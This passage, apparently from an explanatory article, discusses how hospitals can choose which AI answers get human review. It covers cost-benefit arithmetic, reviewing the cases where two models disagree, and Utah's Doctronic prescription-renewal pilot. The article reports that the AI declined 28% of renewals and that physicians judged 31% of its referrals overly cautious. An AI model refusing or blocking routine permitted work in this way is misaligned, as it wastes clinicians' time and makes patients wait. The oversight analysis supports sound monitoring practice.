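chance of an error × chance the reviewer catches it × harm prevented > cost of the review

If a review costs $5, 1% of the answers are wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, each error caught costs $1,000 on average. Checking then makes sense when catching an error prevents more than $1,000 of harm. But the person sorting the questions has to recognize which ones could lead to that much harm. A question about heartburn tablets sounds trivial to someone who doesn't know that the patient takes rilpivirine, an HIV drug that some heartburn medicines can make less effective.

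Another option is to ask a second AI and review the answers on which the two disagree. Two leading models that are each right 92% of the time, and that share mistakes as often as the ones Hossain and colleagues tested, disagree on about 6.5% of two-way choices. Out of 10,000 answers from the first model, 800 are wrong and the second model disagrees with 648. If a person reviews 648 answers and catches every error among them, the results depend on how those answers were chosen:

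| Answers reviewed | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 648 chosen at random | 52 | 748 |
| The 648 on which the models disagree | 324 | 476 |

Reviewing only the answers on which two models disagree finds about six times as many errors for the same effort, but it misses most errors because both models made them. If the models' errors were independent, the models would disagree on 1,472 answers, and reviewing those would find 736 of the 800 errors.

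Utah's other pilot gives some evidence on how serious real disagreements are. In it, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for $4 each. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10% after that. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals in the first five months. When a physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals.

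The second physician therefore sided with the AI in roughly two-thirds of the disputed cases, so many of the disputes may reflect differences between doctors. Similarly, according to slides from the State of Utah, the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But the second physician reviewed only disputed renewals, so this process could raise the approval rate but never lower it. A second review of the other 91% might have found new objections.

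Most of the disagreements don't seem to have been dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic, in its own analysis, rated them from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and that the state had heard of no serious incidents about three months into the pilot.

The AI also declined to renew 28% of the prescriptions, and physicians called 31% of its clinical referrals overly cautious. Each unnecessary referral takes up a clinician's time and makes a patient wait. Doctronic can adjust the AI to approve more renewals, but it might then approve some that it should have referred. These results come from a small sample reviewed by the company's own physicians, and the state has started an independent evaluation.

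Disagreement also helped to pick out doubtful labels in the lung ultrasound study, but Kohli's nine AI judges were sometimes unanimous and wrong.

A hospital that uses disagreement between its AI systems to choose which answers to review should therefore also check a random sample of the answers on which they agree. If a pharmacist reviews 200 of these and finds no errors, the error rate among all the agreed answers is probably below 1.5%, or below 3% if the pharmacist catches only half of the errors. If the pharmacist finds several errors, the systems share too many mistakes for the hospital to rely on their agreement.
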